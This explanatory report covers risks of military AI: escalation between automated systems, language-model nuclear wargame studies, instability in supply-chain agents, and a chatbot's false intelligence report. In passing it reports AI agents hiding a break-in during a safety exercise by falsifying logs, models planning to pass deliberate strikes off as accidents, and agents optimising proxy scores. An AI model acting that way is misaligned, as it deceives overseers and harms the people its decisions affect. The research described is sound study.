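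Human labelling and shadow mode reduce these risks, but how well they work depends on what the testers compare the new model with. In the nets example, a model retrained on the strike record would match that record more often than its predecessor did, so it would look like an improvement. The benchmark needs some cases that did not come from the weapon's own strikes.

Releasing new versions quickly makes this problem harder. News that a burnt lorry was carrying flour might take a week to reach headquarters. By then, an army that released four versions of its system a day would have trained 28 more on a record that counted destroying the lorry as a success.

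## What happens when opposing automated systems react to each other?

Opposing automated systems can push each other into a fight that neither side wanted, even if each works as designed. As in the patrol example, each system reacts to the effects of its own output, but here those effects reach it through the enemy's response instead of its own records. Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with automated boats, and each has programmed its fleet to answer a challenge with slightly more force than it met. A current carries one boat over the line. The other side sends two boats to meet it, the first side sends three, and before long both fleets are facing each other.

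### Two multipliers

In the simplest model, each side responds to the other's last move with a move *k* times as large. If the first move has size 1, the *n*th response has size *k*ⁿ. The tenth response therefore has size about 6.2 when *k* = 1.2, but only about 0.11 when *k* = 0.8, in which case the incident fades.

Real opponents will rarely have the same multiplier. If side A's is *a* and side B's is *b*, then after ten responses, five by each side, the latest move is (*ab*)⁵ times the size of the original. The exchange grows whenever *ab* is above 1, so a side can answer every move with a smaller one and still end up in an escalating fight. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1.3, the product is 1.17, and the tenth response is more than twice the size of the original move.

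A's testers would have trouble discovering this. If they ran their system against a copy of itself, ten responses would shrink the move to 0.35, and they would reasonably conclude that the system reduces escalation. But it does so only against opponents with *b* below about 1.11. The testers cannot measure *b*, because the enemy keeps its software secret and may change the settings in a crisis.

In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing software accidentally drove up the price of a book about flies by reacting to each other. One seller, aiming to be slightly cheaper, set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The price passed $23 million before anybody stepped in.

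Misperception can have the same effect. Suppose both navies want to match each other exactly, but each one's sensors overstate the size of the other's moves by 10%. The multiplier is then 1.1, and after ten responses a move is about 2.6 times the size of the first. In its own records, each navy would appear only to have matched the other.

The faster the systems respond to each other, the further they can escalate before a person can stop them. If each response is *k* times as large as the last and takes *τ* seconds, and a person needs *T* seconds to understand the situation and intervene, the move grows by a factor of *k* raised to the power *T*/*τ* in that time. Suppose *k* is 1.2 and the person takes a minute, which is about as long as the Patriot crew had. The move grows to 1.7 times its original size with a response every 20 seconds, 8.9 times with one every 5 seconds, and about 56,000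 times with one every second, although one side would run out of boats long before that.

The model leaves out a great deal. Real systems may ignore small moves, ammunition is limited, and a frightened government may back down as the stakes rise. The model can't predict how likely a war is, but it explains why testing each system separately could miss the danger.

### Five seconds in Chicago

Financial markets provide a well-documented real case. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the US market regulators CFTC and SEC, traced the start of the crash to one large order.

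Markets were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program aimed to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

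High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They avoid holding many at once, so they soon began to sell, and then to pass the same contracts rapidly among themselves. This increased the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. In an invented example, the program would sell 1,800 contracts a minute when the volume was 20,000 a minute. If fast traders raised the volume to 60,000 by passing contracts among themselves, it would sell 5,400, even though no new long-term buyer had arrived. Volume stopped being a useful proxy for willing buyers once the programs were trading mainly with each other.

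In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to rise even though the fund's program was still selling. The fund's order alone therefore does not explain the collapse, which also depended on how other programs reacted. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

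Individual shares crashed next. Many firms' trading systems had paused, each by its own rule, which left few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an account from inside the investigation, reports that firms told investigators they had pulled back partly because they could not tell whether the prices were real or a data error. Berman compares their uncoordinated pauses to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. The pause in Chicago helped because it stopped everyone at once.

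Deliberate deception may also have played a part. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to placing fake orders, which US authorities said had contributed to the crash. But nobody planned the crash itself. High-frequency traders sold as prices fell, but Berman's analysis does not support the popular view that they started the selling.

### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that something similar could happen between armies. He warned of a "flash war" in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) and developed the argument in a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

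Faster reactions win fights, so each side has a reason to hand more decisions to machines, even if its commanders would rather not. Those machines then face enemy software that nobody on their own side has seen. If the two systems react badly to each other, the fighting could spread before anyone understands what started it.

Regulators have contained this danger in markets with circuit breakers. After the flash crash, for example, they introduced a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Scharre points out that battlefields have no equivalent way to call a timeout. No one has the power to stop two armies at once, as an exchange can stop all its traders. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades after the market closed, but losses in battle, such as a sunk ship, can't be reversed.

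Scharre adds that people can follow vague orders, such as an order to defend themselves without starting a war. A sailor who sees a war coming may respond less forcefully than usual, or doubt the instruments, as a Soviet officer did during the false missile alarm of 1983. But the automated boats would keep using the multiplier their programmers set.

He notes that missiles and aircraft still need time to travel, so a missile exchange might last hours and a ground invasion days or weeks. He thinks large-scale fighting at speeds beyond human control may be 30 or 40 years away, but it could come sooner. He also expected only isolated use of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, but within a year of the interview Ukraine was reporting dozens of self-targeting Molniya drones a day.

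Scharre expects automation to come much sooner in cyberspace, where nothing has to move physically. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes two recent break-ins by AI agents. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia said an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. An automated defence might treat such a break-in as an attack by the agents' home country and strike back.

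No flash war has been recorded, but this is weak evidence of safety because automated weapons have rarely faced each other. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 trials, even 100 peaceful encounters would be compatible with about a 3% chance of a flash war in each encounter.

A better reason for optimism is that governments don't want to lose control. In its discussion of nuclear risk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that militaries want systems that work and leaders want to stay free to choose in a crisis, so both have reason to avoid automating the most dangerous decisions. It predicts that a country will be less cautious if it doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Such a country might accept a risky automated system because waiting seems even riskier.

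### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers cannot stage a real nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they have had language models role-play one. The results are more relevant to decision-support systems and language-model agents than to drones.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which five language models, now long out of date, played the leaders of eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear strikes.

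*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

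At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and one threatened a strategic strike, on the enemy's homeland, in 76%. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give these totals in a critique of the study. The rates for each model were lower because often only one side crossed the line:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
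|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. The other player saw the action but did not learn that it was an accident.

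Threats seldom led the opponent to de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which the opponent's next move was known, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of them. No player chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action chosen, returning to the starting position, made up 6.9% of all actions.

GPT-5.2's games also showed that an opponent's record can mislead. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Even if a military could measure its enemy's multiplier in peacetime, the multiplier might change in a crisis. However, the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effect of other scenario details.

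### How much the set-up matters

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which eight models gave about 380,000 answers to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike ranged from 8% to 23%.

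The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne's 95% figure counts whole games. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the scenarios and models, and from the way the players provoked each other.

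League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the war games are designed. They put two AI players into a border crisis between nuclear powers, let them write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and gave them no set goals. The players found ways to avoid war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was then told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. This looks like a case of the misstated goals described earlier, since the instruction apparently did not rule out winning by nuclear war. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its moves, so they don't know which difference mattered.

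A biased menu is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Payne's menu offered plenty of peaceful options, and the players saw each option's description but not the number that ranked its severity. Jensen and colleagues tested the objection by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two experts matched 28 of these to the answer the same model usually gave. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. So a fixed menu distorts the results somewhat, mostly by leaving out milder choices.

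Sentences stressing a threat to national survival and mentioning a nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points, but had no significant effect on most models. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

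Perhaps their most worrying result for a military buyer is that a model often gave different answers to the same question. When the researchers asked each question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A military using such a model would not have a fixed multiplier even on its own side.

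A harder objection to answer is that the stakes were simulated, so the models faced no real losses. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that Payne's scenarios were extreme and that he did not use the companies' best models. Panda and Reddie argue that such games show how language models behave, not how people behave in a crisis. They suspect that the models learned to escalate from training texts full of deterrence theory. Payne largely accepts this limit. He presents the work as a study of how machines reason, and says that simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human behaviour. Human players in wargames don't face real stakes either, yet in an earlier simulated US–China crisis, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

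Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly suggests using these games to stress-test models that might influence decisions. A game can expose a failure, but a peaceful result does not prove that a model is safe. Matlin also warns that when a language model acts as the referee, its descriptions of what happened can escalate the crisis.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

Rivals have managed similar risks before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years in which their ships and aircraft had harassed each other at close range. The agreement set rules for signalling and keeping clear, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) cites it as an example of adversaries cooperating to avoid miscalculation.

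*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on it, under which countries would share information about where they deploy military systems that use machine learning. Under such an agreement, each navy in the strait could learn how the other's boats normally behave and so mistake fewer harmless moves for challenges. The idea is still at an early stage. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed its $100,000 grant to CNAS for work on the subject. One participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

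At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that the proposed hotline would let each side tell the other when an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack. In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

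A notice like that would have been useful in Payne's game, where a player could not tell an accident from an attack. But the other side has to believe it. Some of Payne's models produced plans to exploit their accidents by letting the opponent think they were deliberate. A government could also call a deliberate attack an accident.

Trust between the United States and China is low. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, the two governments agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes. Paul Triolo, a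 technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to share with each other.

Hotlines can also stop working when they are most needed. China suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reported that defence officials from both countries held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, a procedure for reporting incidents and a joint review after each incident. It also recommends adapting the existing defence telephone link to cover military AI.

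Even a working hotline takes minutes to use, which is fast enough for a stand-off between ships that lasts for days but too slow for systems that respond every second. Restraint has to be built into those systems. In the model, one side can provide it alone. If A's boats wait ten minutes before each response, the whole exchange slows down, however fast B's boats are, and if A sets *a* low enough, the exchange dies out. But A's boats would be just as slow and mild if B really were attacking. A would therefore want B to accept the same limits, and to check that B had done so. Scharre doubts that such checks are possible with current methods because, unlike missile silos, the rules in a rival's software can't be seen.

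## What can go wrong when AI agents run military supply?

AI agents that run military supply can order far too much, leave a unit short of supplies because it is expensive to reach, or miss a need that nobody told them about. Over-ordering can build up like the escalation between the two navies, except that all the agents are on the same side. A depot's agent reacts to a battalion's orders and a factory's agent reacts to the depot's, and each can turn a small change into a bigger one. The evidence about AI agents comes mostly from simulations of commercial supply chains, while the documented military failures involve older software that follows fixed rules.

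### How ten extra shells become 270

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as orders pass from the end user up a supply chain. It can happen without AI, and even if everyone follows a sensible-looking rule.

Suppose an artillery unit fires 100 shells a week (the figures are invented). A delivery takes a week, so the unit, its depot and the factory each keep two weeks' worth of shells in stock or on order, one week's worth to cover the delivery time and one in reserve. Each assumes that weekly demand will stay at its latest level. In week 2 the unit starts firing 110 shells a week.

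| Week | Shells fired | Unit orders | Depot orders | Factory starts making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 |
| 5 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

In week 2 the unit replaces the 110 shells it fired and raises its stock target from 200 to 220, so it orders 130. The depot sees only that order, so it assumes the unit now needs 130 a week. It raises its own target from 200 to 260 and orders 190. By the same reasoning, the factory starts making 370, and a week later it has so many shells in stock that it makes none.

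If each level keeps *L* weeks' worth of supplies, a sudden rise in the orders it receives makes the orders it sends rise by 1 + *L* times as much. Three levels multiply the rise by (1 + *L*)³. Here *L* is 2, so ten extra shells become 270. If deliveries took three weeks, *L* would be 4 and the factory would start making 1,350 shells.

Military delays can be much longer than that. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, Adarryl Roberts said in October, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Roberts is chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys supplies and spare parts for the US armed forces.

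If each level planned from the average of the last four weeks' orders, the factory's peak would fall from 370 shells to about 134. But the unit, depot and factory would then take four weeks to fully register a real increase.

Sharing information helps too. If the depot and factory could see how many shells the unit was firing, they would each raise their targets only to 220, and the factory would start making 170. Waller (2026), in *The Army doesn’t need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture*, recommends going further and letting a central office resupply units according to what they use, as some retailers' suppliers do. He imagines two battalions that each send an emergency request for fuel after an unplanned manoeuvre. Radio links are unreliable, so headquarters has incomplete information, and the rush deliveries use up scarce transport. Waller argues that without clear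 rules about who may order what, AI would only make the swings faster. He is reasoning from commercial practice, and a central office would also be a valuable target for the enemy.

### Four agents and 25 weeks of beer

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and every week each player decides how much beer to order. Players pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't yet fill. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to each other, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. In the standard version, customers buy four units a week for four weeks and then eight a week.

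The researchers gave each role to a separate agent and ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. They compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Earlier research found that experienced managers and students get similar results in this game.

The agents did well on average. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini kept costs 33% below those of the student teams. The best configuration gave a small model, Qwen-3 4B, better instructions, shared data and a spending limit, and kept costs up to 80% below the students'. An older model, GPT-4o mini, ran up roughly twice the students' costs when it had no such help.

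The averages hide some very bad runs. These are the results without any help:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The reported savings imply that the student teams' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900, so GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than the average student team's. Customers bought the same amounts in every run, so the difference in cost came from the agents' choices. A company might accept an occasional bad quarter in exchange for a low average cost, but an army can't repeat a campaign 30 times to get the average result.

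### Why the same game produced different orders

Long and colleagues call this problem agent bullwhip, meaning that differences between repeated runs grow as they pass up the supply chain or as time goes on. Let σ²(*k*, *t*) be the variance, across runs, of the order that level *k* places in week *t*. Agent bullwhip occurs if

σ²(*k*, *t*) > σ²(*k* − 1, *t*) or σ²(*k*, *t* + 1) > σ²(*k*, *t*).

In an invented example, the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 units in week 15 of three runs, and the factory orders 2, 8 and 14. Both average 8 units, but the factory's orders are spread six times as widely, so their variance is 36 times as large.

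The ordinary bullwhip effect is measured by comparing different weeks of one game. Agent bullwhip is measured by comparing the same week across many games, so a planner who watched only one game could not detect it. To rule out changes in demand as the cause, Long and colleagues also ran games in which customers bought four units every week. The agents' orders still varied between runs, mostly at the upper levels and in later weeks.

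Orders varied widely between runs even when the researchers asked the model for each order 10 times, and later 100 times, and used the most common answer. They blame the way the models make decisions. Without special training, the models overreacted to unfilled orders and failed to account for beer already on its way. If a model misses a shipment of 12 units, most of its 100 answers will leave it out too, so the result repeats the mistake. Taking the most common answer can remove some of the randomness, but a small difference that remains in week 3 changes the stock levels on which every later order depends.

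### What spending limits and training achieved

Long and colleagues then capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. Average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper reports a saving for Qwen-3 4B of 3% in one place and 22% in another. The 22% figure comes from the more detailed comparison, in which the cap also cut the cost of the worst run by 45%.

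Setting a spending limit requires knowing roughly what demand will be. The researchers knew the exact demand in the simulation. A military limit based on peacetime use would block panic orders, but it would also block genuine ones in the first week of an offensive.

Further training worked even better. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-3 4B on many simulated games with randomly varying demand. A single model learned all four roles, and separate copies then played the standard game, each seeing only its own role's information. The average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. This suggests that much of the instability came from a lack of relevant training, although the test was a simulation with simple demand.

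Training also backfired when the researchers trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs. The chain then did worse than with no training at all. The main difference from the successful training was that all four roles had trained one shared model there, which could learn from the whole chain. A depot can cut its own costs by leaving its neighbours with the shortages, but this doesn't seem to explain the failure, because the successful training also scored each role on its own costs, and that worked better than scoring every role on the total. If an army's fuel depot, transport unit and contractor each trained their own agent, the result might be closer to the version that failed.

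Telling all the agents what customers were currently buying cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of the swings helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but more advanced models did worse with the additions than with current demand alone.

### Are people any steadier?

People can order far more erratically than language models in the Beer Game. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a 20-week version with four models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, including GPT-5, and compared them with two earlier human groups. When players could not see each other's stocks, the average variance of their orders ranged from 29 to 58 for the models and was 1,148 and 8,434 for the two human groups.

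A few extreme human players account for most of that gap. The median variance was between 12 and 23 for the models and between 20 and 31 for people, so a typical person was only somewhat less steady than a typical agent. But the extremes matter for an army, because one extreme order can empty a depot.

The result doesn't contradict Long and colleagues, because Jiang and colleagues measured how much orders swung within a game, not whether an agent would make the same decisions if the game were repeated. Their agents also showed the ordinary bullwhip effect, with order variance rising by 74% to 82% along the chain.

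A simple formula may be harder for AI agents to beat than people are. Jiang and colleagues tested a formula that adjusts stock to a moving average of recent demand and found no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Two programs trained by reinforcement learning did show a significant effect. Before letting a language model place its supply orders, an army should at least check that the model outperforms a formula like this one.

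Testing should also cover the whole supply chain. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested how older models manage inventory. GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 avoided common human errors when they placed one-off orders, but they did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in demand cause larger swings in orders further up the chain.

### The unit that costs most to reach

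An agent can order the right amount of supplies and still send them to the wrong place. As with weapons, the cause may be a proxy goal that leaves out something the designers care about.

Suppose three units each ask for 10 tonnes of supplies, and the army has 30 truck-hours. Delivering a tonne takes one truck-hour for unit A, two for unit B and five for unit C, which is in the mountains. The designers tell the agent to maximise the average share of each request that it fills.

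An hour of driving raises A's share by 10 percentage points, B's by 5 and C's by 2. The agent therefore fills A's request first, then B's, and together these use all 30 hours. The other rows show what happens if the designers guarantee every unit at least 30% of its request, or require equal shares.

| Rule | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
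| At least 30% each | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Equal shares | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

A commander who saw only the last column would choose the rule that leaves C with nothing. The longer C goes without supplies, the less the agent gains by sending them. If C still needs the first day's 10 tonnes as well as the second day's, it asks for 20, and an hour of driving then raises its share by only one percentage point.

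A minimum share prevents this, but the right minimum depends on the battle. If A is about to face an attack while C is quiet and has a full store of food, giving C half of the truck-hours would be a mistake. The agent cannot weigh these needs unless somebody tells it what the supplies are for.

Readiness scores can cause similar trouble. A battalion might have 100 vehicles, of which 18 lorries and two bridge-layers are broken. A lorry takes two hours to repair and a bridge-layer takes 20, and the mechanics have 40 hours. An agent scored on the share of vehicles ready to move would repair all the lorries and report 98% readiness. Repairing the bridge-layers instead would bring readiness to only 82%, but without them the battalion might be unable to cross the first river it reached. Unlike the officers who inflated body counts in Vietnam, the agent would have reported accurate figures, so an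 audit of its records would find no error.

### What past consumption leaves out

A forecast based on past consumption does not account for an offensive that is planned but has not started. Suppose the artillery unit has been firing 100 shells a week and then fires 400 a week for four weeks. Software that averages the last four weeks predicts a weekly need of 175 shells after the first week of the offensive, 250 after the second and 325 after the third. The forecast reaches 400 after the fourth week, when the offensive is over and the unit needs 100 again.

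Demand for military spare parts is known to be hard to forecast. SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, lists changes in the pace of operations among the reasons to expect large errors in forecasts by the US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA). The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for the US Congress, has linked weak forecasting to excess military stocks and criticised DLA for lacking measures of what its forecasting efforts cost and returned.

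Telling the software about the offensive in advance would create another place from which the date could leak. The supply orders might also reveal the plan, because an enemy who saw a depot's ammunition orders quadruple could infer that an attack was coming.

Regular deliveries can also help the enemy. General Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, said in September that military supply chains built around regular processes and just-in-time delivery had created a "self-induced vulnerability" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). Enemies can use AI to find the patterns. Reed wants AI to randomise routes, but he warned that an enemy might manipulate the algorithms.

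Choosing routes at random makes convoys harder to ambush but slower on average, so an agent scored only on speed won't do it. Suppose one road to a base takes two hours and two others take three. An agent scored on speed always takes the two-hour road, so an ambush there catches every convoy. An agent that picks a road at random averages two hours and 40 minutes, and the same ambush catches one convoy in three. The safer agent gets a lower score unless the scoring also counts the danger of being predictable.

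Captain Lydia Aguirre of the US Army is more confident than Reed in lean supply. Writing in the Army's logistics magazine, Aguirre wants AI to choose routes that avoid ambushes, and argues that AI forecasts would make just-in-time delivery possible and reduce stockpiles (Aguirre 2026, *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*). Smaller stocks would weaken the bullwhip effect, because *L* would be lower, but they would also leave a unit with less to fall back on when a convoy is late or the forecast fails to predict an offensive.

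### Contracts that no buyer saw

The clearest recorded military case is PACE, a program that the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) introduced in 2004 to automate buying. PACE asked suppliers for quotes, compared them and awarded contracts of up to $100,000. It followed rules that people had written rather than learning its own. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Governing the Procurement Automated Contract Evaluation System Need Improvement* (2012), PACE awarded 333,304 contracts worth more than $1.5 billion in three years, with no human step between the request for quotes and the award.

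A guide from one Defense Logistics Agency directorate stated that a "successful PACE item is never viewed by a buyer". The agency wanted this because it was short of contracting staff and needed them for more complicated purchases. But this measure of success leaves out whether the price was fair and whether the goods arrived on time, and the auditors found weaknesses in both.

PACE used the same percentage to check whether prices were reasonable on all purchases above $3,000. A percentage that allowed $750 on a small purchase allowed $22,500 on one worth $90,000. The auditors called the percentage generally excessive and concluded that DLA had not ensured the best value on 91,413 purchases. They did not establish how much, if anything, DLA had overpaid.

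The delays are more troubling. DLA sent all the highest-priority requests, and some from the next two levels, to emergency buyers instead of PACE. It left the rest from those two levels in PACE because it feared it had too few emergency buyers. The auditors had delivery dates for 15,462 of these urgent requests. On average, PACE took 23 days to award a contract, and the goods arrived about 76 days after the request. PACE took 84 days to award a contract for 40 medical headlamps and 73 days to award one for 360 elastic bandages.

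Every request carried a priority code showing its urgency, but PACE treated most of these urgent requests as routine purchases. The auditors did not compare the delays with how long a human buyer would have taken for the same goods, so the figures don't show how much of the delay automation caused. The auditors also warned of possible harm to combat units but did not document any.

DLA rejected the finding that PACE had unlawfully used contracting officers' electronic signatures, but agreed with the recommendations on pricing and urgent requests. Before the report appeared, DLA had changed the software to let each branch adjust the price percentage.

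GAO found that almost $12 billion worth of military spare parts arrived more than 90 days later than expected because the services had underestimated how long purchases would take. Overestimates led the services to commit almost $2 billion too early, also by more than 90 days. These errors predate today's AI, but an agent using the same estimates would also order at the wrong time.

### What the software decides today

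DLA has continued its automated buying, and from June 2023 to May 2024 its software made about 151,311 awards worth $1.086 billion, or roughly $7,200 each. Handling them manually would have required more than 400 extra contracting specialists, according to *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades* (Perry, 2025). DLA's purchasing rules make nearly all goods candidates for automated requests for quotes. Staff can exclude particular purchases, but they must record the reason and report it monthly, according to *13.003 Policy*.

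It is less clear how much newer AI decides. In *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, Konkel (2026) reported in September that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" already run autonomously at the agency, citing its chief information officer. That number is little guide to what the bots may do without approval. Many may be doing clerical work, since the agency has said its pipeline of bots grows as employees spot routine processes to automate. In March, Roberts said AI would mainly pull together scattered data for analysts and buyers and would not do anything the agency wasn't already doing (Defense Logistics Agency, *A conversation with the chief information officer*, 2026).

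The agency also says that people remain at the centre of every "mission-critical" decision. In the same announcement (Chada, 2026, in *Decision Advantage*), it mentions automating millions of acquisition actions. Both statements can be true if the automated purchases are minor, but the bandages show how hard it is to tell in advance which purchases are minor.

Combat units seem to be at an earlier stage. The Marine Corps is testing a "logistics decision engine" that would work across a whole theatre of war (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). In November, US soldiers in Hawaii tested uncrewed supply vehicles from six companies. Some could not handle the terrain or carried their loads too high to be stable, and the Army plans another round of trials before deciding what to buy (MeriTalk, *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*).

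Planning software for fuel is further along. The company Air says its system cut the time needed to plan resupply from 36 hours to about one in an Army-led exercise, as ExecutiveBiz's *Air, ARA Partner on Battlefield Fuel Data Delivery* (2026) reported. That figure comes from the seller and measures only speed, not the quality of the plans. Air says people keep control of the vehicles while its software only plans, sets priorities and coordinates, but the unit in the mountains lost its supplies at the priority-setting step.

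## Why does human approval not always stop an error?

Human approval can fail to stop an error because the person approving often sees only the software's conclusion and lacks the time or separate evidence to test it. The supply officer, for example, saw an inflated diesel order but not the forecast behind it. Two much more serious cases, both from the US war with Iran, came to light in 2026. In one, people caught the error just in time, but in the other, missiles hit a school.

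### The ship with the wrong cargo

In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed on CNN in September that the report was false.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Commanders took the report as accurate. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's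 mistake, and called off the boarding.

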